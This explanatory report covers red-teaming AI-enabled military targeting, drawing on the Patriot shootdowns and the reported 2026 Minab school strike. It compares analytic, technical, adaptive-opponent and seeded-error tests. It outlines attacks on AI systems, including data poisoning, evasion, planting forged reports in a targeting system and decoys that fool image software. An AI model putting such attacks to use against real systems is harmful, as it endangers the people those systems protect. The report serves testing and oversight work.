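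| The return procedures took no account of where the Patriots could fire | Yes, by putting the air and ground plans side by side | Analytic, with access to both |
| The battery had no direct link to its headquarters and lacked one set of IFF codes | Only after it deployed | Analytic, if it repeated its review in Kuwait |
| A power failure could disable the Tornado's IFF without warning its crew | Probably only by testing that equipment for faults | Technical, if its task included the aircraft |

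A technical team imitating Iraq might have missed the broad criteria. An attacker wants to get a missile past the battery, so the team would have looked for missiles the software failed to recognise. Broadening the criteria would have helped against those attacks but put more friendly aircraft at risk. The team would have needed a separate objective, such as finding an ordinary Allied flight that the software would classify as a missile.

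An analytic team might have noticed that the procedure for an aircraft with failed IFF relied on the crew knowing about the failure. But the air operations centre controlled the flights and the land commander controlled the batteries, so a team working for either one might have read only half of the arrangement.

The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed the whole Patriot deployment. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the board counts eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, or, by the board's ratio, 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. The board found that a largely automatic system, with operators trained to trust its software, was better suited to heavy missile attacks than to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

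Invented figures show why the ratio matters. Suppose the software mistook one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile and never missed a real one. With 41,000 friendly flights and nine enemy missiles, it would raise 41 false alarms, so 82 per cent of the missile symbols on the screen would be friendly aircraft. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, the same 41 false alarms would make up only 4 per cent of the symbols, and trusting the screen would be sensible instead of disastrous.

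An analytic team could have done this arithmetic in advance, since the air planners had a good idea how many flights they would make, but it could not have known that Iraq would fire so few missiles at defended areas. It could fairly have warned only that most of the alarms would be false if Iraq fired just a few missiles.

A technical team would have struggled to measure the danger by random trials. The board estimates that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft on millions of occasions. If each occasion carried a one-in-a-million chance of a shootdown, two million occasions would produce two shootdowns on average. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below one in a million, testers would have needed about three million trials without a shootdown.

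The board found that the encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly in Iraq, and called this "not exactly a surprise" because many training exercises had shown the same problem. It remained puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it. A better red team would have done little to get the problem fixed unless its report had more authority than the exercise results.

The list of causes is clearer now than it could have been in 2003. A review before the invasion would have produced dozens of other plausible worries, such as Iraqi jamming or chemical attack, and someone would have had to decide which to fix first. A good team would probably have written down "crews may trust a false alarm", but it is much less likely that the team would have ranked this above everything else.

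### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, an attack struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Drawing on video, human rights reports and interviews, Associated Press (2026) reports that at least one American missile hit the school. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, but Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, according to the American television station KEYT.

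Pentagon investigators had submitted their findings to Central Command by April, according to KEYT, and in July members of Congress called for their release (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them on 26 November, by O'Connor's account, and does not seem to have done so by early December.

American forces almost certainly used the Maven Smart System heavily in the campaign. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), senior officials said that the system identified the most important targets and helped choose the weapons. Brennan's figure of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days works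 out at about 340 a day, close to the example cell's 300. But many more people shared the work in the campaign, and they may have prepared some targets long before the war, so the rate does not show how long anyone spent checking each one.

#### What officials told the press

Most of what is known about the cause of the strike comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters, and their accounts agree most on the role of outdated intelligence. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the strike was probably due to an intelligence error on the target list. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* cites a person familiar with the preliminary finding, who said Central Command had used coordinates based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. KEYT's sources said the military had believed the site was a Revolutionary Guard naval base.

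Fewer sources support the claim that officers ignored warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that officials had repeatedly set aside warnings to recheck the old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The platform for developing targets also contained alerts that the intelligence needed rechecking.

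According to Shrivastav's *Minab School Strike*, Bloomberg reported in September that reliance on AI, a rushed process and cuts to civilian-protection teams had also contributed. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) attributes similar findings to Pentagon investigators. Several outlets have repeated Bloomberg's account, but that does not corroborate it, and nobody outside the government can check it against the investigators' report.

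#### What is in dispute

AI's role is the least settled part. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Outlook India reports that Palantir, which makes Maven, has said there is no evidence its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision. All three statements could be true, because software can recommend a target from a bad record without malfunctioning, and a human can then approve it.

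Accounts also differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently was not decisive in choosing the school. The evidence that the old data was a cause is therefore much stronger than the evidence that a model error was.

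#### What each team could have found

An analytic team had the best chance of finding the weakness. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated imagery was common, so a team with targeting experience would have known to ask about it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 planned targets rested on records more than five years old. The team could have listed all 50 without knowing that one contained a school. An analyst spending half an hour on each would have needed 25 hours to compare them with recent images.

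*How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the school's site had changed but its intelligence record had not been updated. A technical team might have tested whether an intruder could change the record, but this error arose without one. Planting a false record could still have shown that nothing later in the process caught such errors. But the owner might then have improved the database's passwords without correcting the outdated records.

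The alerts would have been harder for a technical team to judge. If CNN's sources are right, the platform correctly warned its users and they proceeded anyway. A team that checked whether the alerts appeared would have passed the software. An analytic team could have asked who had authority to ignore an alert and whether that person had to give a reason.

How bad that decision looks depends partly on how many targets carried an alert. If 30 of 1,000 did, the staff could have rechecked them fairly quickly. If 700 did, the alerts did little to help a hurried staff pick out the worst cases, and rechecking them all would have delayed much of the attack. The press accounts do not seem to show which figure is closer to the truth.

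A red cell playing Iran as an adaptive opponent would probably have missed the problem. It would have hidden missiles and moved headquarters, but it would have had no reason to convert part of a simulated base into a school. To expose the problem, the organisers would also have had to put an outdated record in Blue's database on purpose.

In the example cell's premortem, the force strikes families sheltering in a supposed warehouse. This is no evidence that a real team would have predicted Minab, because anyone who invents such a case after February 2026 already knows about the school. Better evidence comes from what a team could have known before the war, such as the risk Larry Lewis described to O'Connor. Lewis, who briefed the Defense Science Board's Patriot inquiry two decades ago, said that civilian casualties had often come from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI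 could speed up this kind of error.

Even so, reviewing a single plan might not have been enough. An official told KEYT that the failures behind the strike went back years and involved several layers. A red team with five days and the current target list would have seen only the final layer, and might have recommended a check that a depleted staff could not carry out.

### How far good teams already cover the gaps

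Experienced red teamers could object that these ratings describe mediocre teams. Analytic teams can question data, as the British handbook's quality-of-information check requires. Many technical teams also test people through social engineering, which means tricking someone into giving access or information, for example by phoning an officer and pretending to be technical support.

The objection is strong when a good question is enough to expose the problem. An analytic team that treats every AI output as a claim and asks for its source would probably have avoided counting the depot record twice, and it could have found the old records behind the Minab strike. The team would need access to the people who maintain the data and a charter that lets it question them, but it wouldn't need to program.

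Questions are less useful when the answer requires a measurement. If a supplier says its software is 98 per cent accurate, the team can ask where and when the supplier tested it, but can't learn from discussion how the software performs in snow. Officers also can't reliably report how many errors they miss, because they don't know about them.

Social engineering covers less of the gap than its name suggests, because it tests whether people are suspicious enough of strangers, while automation bias comes from trusting equipment that their own commander has told them to use. All six officers in the example cell might refuse to give a caller their passwords and still approve a wrong nomination in the ninth hour of the shift. A technical team could measure automation bias too, but it would have to stop playing an attacker and watch how the officers handle the software's ordinary mistakes.

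## Choosing and combining red teams for an AI-enabled concept

A commander who asks for a red team without first deciding what it should find out may get one that competently answers the wrong question. Four questions cover most of what a headquarters needs to know about an AI-enabled concept.

| Question | Test | When it can begin |
|---|---|---|
| Is the idea sound? | Analytic red team | Once there is a draft of the concept |
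| Can someone break the system? | Technical red team | Once a working version exists |
| Can the enemy defeat the concept? | Adaptive opponent | As a discussion, once there is a draft; as a full trial, once the staff can use the system |
| Will people catch the system's errors? | Seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among the ordinary output | Once trained staff have something close to the final version |

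How often the software is wrong in ordinary use is a separate matter, which testers can settle only with a random sample of cases.

### A procedure for choosing

The commander starts by writing down the decision the test will inform and the result that would change it. If no result would change the decision, the test is not worth running. For the example cell, the decision might be whether to begin work at 300 nominations a day. The commander might agree in advance to lower that number if the officers catch fewer than 70 per cent of the software's errors.

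The stage of development then rules out some of the tests. While the concept exists only on paper, a technical team has nothing to attack, though its members can point out which designs they would find easiest to break. Once a prototype runs, the team can attack it while the supplier can still change it cheaply. The Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing covers this period. Testing with seeded errors has to wait until the officers are trained and the screen is nearly final, because a catch rate measured on a different screen may not carry over.

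The commander should usually begin with the cheapest remaining test that could stop the concept. An analytic review by six people over five days takes 30 person-days. If it finds that the concept needs twice as many officers as the headquarters has, nobody needs to spend money on attacking the software yet.

One test is often enough. A plan that does not depend on AI may need only an analytic review. If a headquarters moves unchanged software to a new server, a technical team can test the server without another review of the concept. If the only change is that the enemy has adopted a new decoy, the headquarters needs a test against an adaptive opponent. If the headquarters redesigns the officers' screen, it needs a test with seeded errors. A new concept for choosing targets with AI probably needs all four tests, because each would miss some failures that the others are likely to find.

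### Red teaming the whole system

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that current practice concentrates on flaws in individual models and neglects the organisations that use them. It recommends continuing to red team the model while also red teaming the whole system at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

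At inception, the red team asks whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do. During design, it looks at how people might come to rely on the system too much. During maintenance, it checks whether staff get so many alerts that they ignore them. When the system is retired, people may keep old beliefs about what the software can do. An officer who knew that the example cell's old software never nominated schools might assume the same of its replacement.

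Majumdar and colleagues propose that technical specialists look for weaknesses in the model and experts in the field judge its effects in practice. Each group's findings should then guide the other's work. If the analytic team doubts that officers can spot an old record, the technical team can plant one. If the technical team finds that the model misreads snow, the planners can reconsider using it in winter.

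The proposal rests on argument and on experience in cybersecurity, since nobody has compared systems that received both kinds of red teaming with systems that received only one. Majumdar and colleagues concede that lessons from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI, and that somebody still has to build the tools for tracing a weakness across a whole system. Their diagnosis fits the Patriot shootdowns and the Minab strike, where most of the reported causes lay outside any learned model. But a headquarters usually receives its software from a supplier, so it can examine its own procedures and maintenance far more easily than the supplier's data and development, which it would need a contractual right to inspect.

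### What the official rules require

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational testing, which examines whether a system works for its real users in realistic conditions. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as JSP 936, sets rules for British military AI projects throughout their life. The table compares the two documents on the points that matter most for the example cell.

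| | American manual | JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|
| Language models that draft courses of action | Excluded | Included |
| Users | Testers must assess whether users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour | Users must take part in testing, including after retraining |
| Deliberate attack | Live fire tests must include data poisoning, evasion and extraction | Security analysis must cover misleading inputs and poisoned data |
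| Unfamiliar conditions | An independent test set must include examples unlike the training data | Projects must demonstrate safe behaviour outside the conditions the AI was designed for |
| Independent data | Testers must withhold some test data from the developers | Projects must keep training, test and verification data separate |
| Analytic red team | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The American rule on users nearly requires seeded errors, because testers can hardly judge whether officers notice unexpected behaviour unless the test includes some. However, the manual excludes generative AI until the department has better procedures for testing it. In the example cell, the manual would cover the software that nominates targets but not the language model that drafts courses of action.

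Courtney (2026), a US Navy officer, warns in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the Pentagon tests security and operational performance on parallel tracks, so it could field a system that works well until someone attacks it. Courtney correctly notes that the manual does not make adversarial red teaming a formal phase of model testing, but the manual does require attacks in live fire testing, which examines how well a system survives and how much damage it can do. The gap is therefore narrower than Courtney suggests, at least for programmes that undergo live fire tests.

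JSP 936 requires a project to analyse the hazards that AI introduces, but says only that an expert "should" check the output behind risky decisions. It never mentions red teams. A British project could apparently meet every compulsory requirement without asking an outsider whether the concept makes sense, or letting an opponent who is free to choose their own tactics try to defeat it.

The UK Ministry of Defence also describes much of the directive as an ideal to work towards, because many supporting tools are unfinished. According to the UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*, every major organisation in the ministry had appointed a senior officer for responsible AI by 2025. Those appointments make it clearer who is accountable for a system, but they do not show that anyone has tested it well.

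### The case for separate teams

Even if each team's findings should guide the other's work, one reason to keep the two teams separate is that few people can both find an image model's weaknesses and judge whether a series of strikes will help to win a war. The British handbook's ideal red team has six members, so a merged team of that size might have room for only three of each kind of expert.

Secrecy is another reason. Instructions for a working attack would be valuable to an enemy, and an analytic team talks to many people. Members of the technical red team may be contractors who aren't cleared to read the war plan. The UK Ministry of Defence requires a model built from classified data to be classified at least as highly as that data, which further limits who may work on it.

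Separate teams can also check each other. Analysts who hear that the attackers found nothing may stop doubting the software, and attackers who help write the analysts' critique may look only for the weaknesses it mentions. If two teams independently worry about the same forged report, the commander has more reason to worry than if one member of a combined team had persuaded the rest.

Complete separation would leave nobody to examine how the plan uses the software. A sensible compromise is to keep two teams under one sponsor, have each record its initial findings separately, and then bring them together for a day. The technical team can describe an effect without revealing the method. For example, an analyst needs to know that a forged report can become a nomination within an hour, but does not need the text of the report.

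### Unsafe approvals without an attacker

Some accidents happen even though every component works and nobody attacks the system. Safety engineers look for them with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Majumdar and colleagues draw on her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) in their recommendations.

STPA treats safety as a matter of control. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as a strike on civilians or the escape of a missile launcher. They then diagram who instructs whom and what information comes back. For each instruction, or control action, they ask how it could lead to a loss if someone fails to give it, gives it when it is unsafe, gives it at the wrong time or lets it last for the wrong length of time. Finally, they work out why each of these might happen.

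In the example cell, one control action is an officer's approval of a nomination.

| What is wrong with the approval | Example | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing | A real launcher drives away while its nomination waits | The queue does not put moving targets first |
| It is unsafe | An officer approves a depot where families are sheltering | The file does not show the age of its record |
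| It comes too early | An officer approves a building before the new image arrives | The screen allows approval while an image request is open |
| It lasts too long | A unit strikes in the evening on a morning approval | Approvals do not expire |

An analytic team could easily miss an approval that lasts too long. The software may have been right at nine and the officer may have checked the nomination properly, but people entered the building at noon. The cell could prevent this by making every approval lapse after four hours unless an officer looks at a new image.

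That rule would take time the officers don't have. If a quarter of the cell's approvals, about 295 a day, waited longer than four hours, the officers would have to recheck about 74. At three minutes each, the rechecks would take 222 minutes, more than a third of one officer's shift. The commander would have to add staff, accept fewer nominations or shorten the wait before a strike.

STPA is more systematic than a premortem because the analysts have to consider every control action in the diagram. It produces no probabilities, though, and analysts who leave the strike unit out of the diagram will not discover that approvals can last too long. The UK Ministry of Defence requires hazard analysis but does not prescribe a method, so a British project could use STPA. STPA helps a red team mainly by identifying specific things to test.

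### A combined exercise for the example cell

Suppose the cell has a working version of its software, six trained officers and a month before the software goes into use. The analytic team spends the first five days reviewing the concept and identifies the same five assumptions as before. The sponsor adds a sixth about forged reports, assigns each assumption to whoever can test it, and decides which result from each test would require a change.

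| Assumption | Who tests it | Test | Result that would force a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target database is current | Analytic team | Compare 100 random records with recent images | More than five are out of date |
| Twelve minutes is enough for a check | Test staff | Seed errors at 12 and 8 minutes per check | Officers catch fewer than 70% |
| The enemy will not learn what the software looks for | Adaptive opponent | Let Red see each day's strikes and build decoys | A decoy wins approval within a week |
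| All six officers work a full shift | Analytic team | Read three months of duty rosters | Two are absent on more than one day in ten |
| The language model's drafts include every serious course of action | Technical team and two planners | Have the planners write their own options before they see the drafts | The drafts omit an option the commander would have considered |
| Forged reports do not become targets | Technical team | Plant reports in a copy of the system | An officer approves one |

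Each threshold is a judgement about how much risk the commander will accept. Setting the thresholds before the tests makes it harder to explain away a bad result. If the planners keep the concept unchanged despite a bad result, they should record why.

The technical team works on a copy of the system while the test staff run the seeded errors on recorded data. Red starts only after the officers finish the seeded errors, because a week of deception by Red would probably make them unusually suspicious. As in the J9901 missile experiment, Red and the cell could first talk through their intended moves and fix the obvious weaknesses.

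The tests are more useful together. Suppose Red gets a wreck approved by covering it with a camouflage net. The technical team can then run the software on 200 versions of the image, with different nets, shapes and shadows, to find out what caused the error. The test staff can add some of those images to a later round of seeded errors. Without Red's example, the technical team might have spent the week on printed patterns that no enemy would bother to make. The cell would know that it lost, but it needs the technical team to find out which feature of the wreck was responsible.

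### How many seeded errors to use

The officers' catch rate takes the most careful planning, because a small test could easily miss a serious decline. Suppose the officers catch 80 per cent of errors with 12 minutes for each check, and the commander wants to know if this falls to 60 per cent with eight minutes. By convention, the test should have no more than a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference when there is none (the significance level) and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of this size if it is real (the power). The number of seeded errors needed in each condition is approximately:

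*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 78

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance level and power. The middle expression measures how much the results would vary by chance, and the last expression is the square of the fall. The test needs about 80 seeded errors at 12 minutes and another 80 at eight minutes. To detect a fall from 80 to 70 per cent, it would need about 290 in each condition.

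These figures assume that every judgement is independent, but a careless officer will tend to miss several errors and a careful one will catch several. If *m* is the number of errors each officer sees and *r* is the correlation between one officer's judgements, the number of independent judgements that *n* errors are worth is:

*n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*]

Suppose a different group of six officers works in each condition and *r* is 0.05. Eighty errors are then equivalent to only about 50 independent ones, and the test needs about 228 in each condition to make up for this. If *r* is 0.1, six officers cannot provide the equivalent of more than 60 independent judgements, however many errors they see, so the test would need more officers.

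Having the same officers work in both conditions is better, because constant differences in their skill then largely cancel out. Some uncertainty remains, because losing four minutes may affect some officers far more than others and these six may differ from their replacements, so eighty errors per condition is a minimum.

The test staff could seed errors in 4 per cent of the nominations. At 12 minutes per check, the six officers would see 12 seeded errors a day, or 84 in seven days. At eight minutes per check, they would see 18 a day among 450 nominations, or 90 in five days. Half the officers should start with each condition so that practice does not favour either one.

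The seeded errors should resemble the software's ordinary mistakes, so the best source for them is the software's past wrong nominations. The test staff should also count how many sound nominations the officers reject, because an officer who rejected every nomination would catch all the seeded errors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* describes a related problem in a DARPA project on AI for air combat. Test pilots who could override the AI often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. The memo recommends that the Pentagon measure how people and AI perform together as well as how the model performs alone.

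Suppose the officers catch 68 of the 84 errors (81 per cent) in 12-minute checks and 54 of the 90 (60 per cent) in eight-minute checks. The difference is 21 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 8 to 34 points, or wider after allowing for differences between officers. The eight-minute result is below the commander's 70 per cent threshold, so if two officers fall ill, the cell should keep the 12-minute check and process only 200 nominations.

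Even the 81 per cent is probably too high. With the software's own errors included, about 6 per cent of the nominations in the test were wrong, three times the usual share, and people tend to check more carefully when they keep finding mistakes. The test staff could seed two errors a day instead of 12, but seeding 80 would then take 40 days.

### Whether there is time

The whole exercise takes 24 days: five for the analytic review, 12 for the seeded errors and seven for Red's trial, with the technical team working in parallel. The length matters in the United States because the Pentagon's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (January 2026) directs officials to get the latest AI models to users within 30 days of public release. The strategy also creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and it lists testing among the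 possible "blockers".

The US Department of War argues that military AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Commercial models improve so quickly that a force using last year's model gives up a real advantage. The department also expects to learn faster by giving operators AI, collecting their feedback within days and updating the software before the enemy can adapt.

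In the example cell, delaying an update can let more bad targets through. The earlier update halves the number of wrong nominations. If the officers catch as large a share as before, 0.6 get through each day instead of 1.2, so waiting 30 days to adopt the new version would let through 18 more bad targets than adopting it at once. But if they catch only half of the new version's mistakes, 1.5 get through each day, and adopting it at once would let through nine more over the 30 days than waiting. Whether adopting it at once is better therefore depends on the catch rate, which nobody knows without a test.

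Kane and Chaudhry agree that the Pentagon had to remove many of its old barriers, but argue that rushing evaluation defeats the purpose of rapid adoption. They say that users learn to distrust and avoid a model when nobody has worked out how it fails. Kane and Chaudhry also note that the department missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. This shows that the programme was behind schedule, but not that hurried testing caused the delay.

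A presidential memorandum of 5 June kept the one-month deadline. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it made assurance (work to ensure that AI is reliable and controllable) one of its four pillars, but did not name an office for this work or direct any money to it. That is a strong practical objection, because somebody has to pay for the 24-day exercise and provide the officers for it.

Software authorisation may cause more delay than red teams do. Courtney reports that the armed services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software for their networks, so they would miss the 30-day deadline even if nobody tested the concept. Courtney proposes matching the review to the risk. An office chatbot would get an automated review in 72 hours, and a mission-support tool, such as one for logistics, would get a review in 15 days. AI for targeting would go through the full process.

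This is a sensible way to save time if the level of review depends on the use, because the same language model might tidy meeting minutes in one office and draft courses of action in another. Courtney gives no cost estimates and expects the services to resist a joint board that could overrule their own testers.

According to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), recent reforms have made British procurement faster but may not have dealt with what is unusual about AI. The report recommends developing a market of trusted suppliers and assurance providers, which might give a headquarters access to outside testers.

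### What to repeat after a model update

A headquarters can save most of this time by separating evidence about the concept from evidence about one version of the software. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) suggests a convenient format, in which a project lists claims about its system and attaches the evidence for each. The example cell might claim that its officers catch at least 70 per cent of errors and attach the results of the seeded test. When a new version arrives, the staff can mark the evidence that no longer applies.

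| Evidence | After a model update |
|---|---|
| Analytic review | Keep it, but recheck any assumption about the software, its speed or the number of nominations |
| STPA diagram | Keep it unless the update changes who decides or what they see |
| Random sample of the software's accuracy | Repeat it, because the old failure rate belongs to the old version |
| Technical attacks | Rerun every attack that worked and try new ones |
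| Seeded errors | Repeat them, using the new version's own mistakes |
| Trial against an adaptive opponent | Repeat it if the new version reacts differently to Red's decoys |

Official rules support much of this. The UK Ministry of Defence requires projects to test both old and new behaviour after an update. The US Department of Defense requires testers to help evaluate the changes that updates cause, and wants fielded systems to be able to return to an earlier version if a new one causes trouble.

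The staff can find the new version's mistakes by running it on last month's 9,000 nominations. If it is wrong about 1 per cent of them, they will have about 90 errors, just enough for one round of seeding. They need the right answers to identify these errors, so they should keep a record of how each nomination turned out.

At 12 seeded errors a day, the officers' part of the test takes seven days. Suppose the whole retest takes ten days, network authorisation takes no longer, and the cell uses the old version until the retest is finished. The new version would then enter service ten days after its release, well within the 30-day deadline. If the supplier released a new version every 30 days, the cell would never use one more than 40 days old.

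Staffing is the harder problem. Six officers testing for seven days would use 42 of the 180 shifts they work in a 30-day month. The cell has no shifts to spare, so it would need two more officers to keep up with monthly releases. The Federation of American Scientists notes that experts have not agreed on how often to retest a system in use. A headquarters that cannot find two more officers could adopt only every third release and test it, which would break the 30-day rule but keep untested versions out of the cell.
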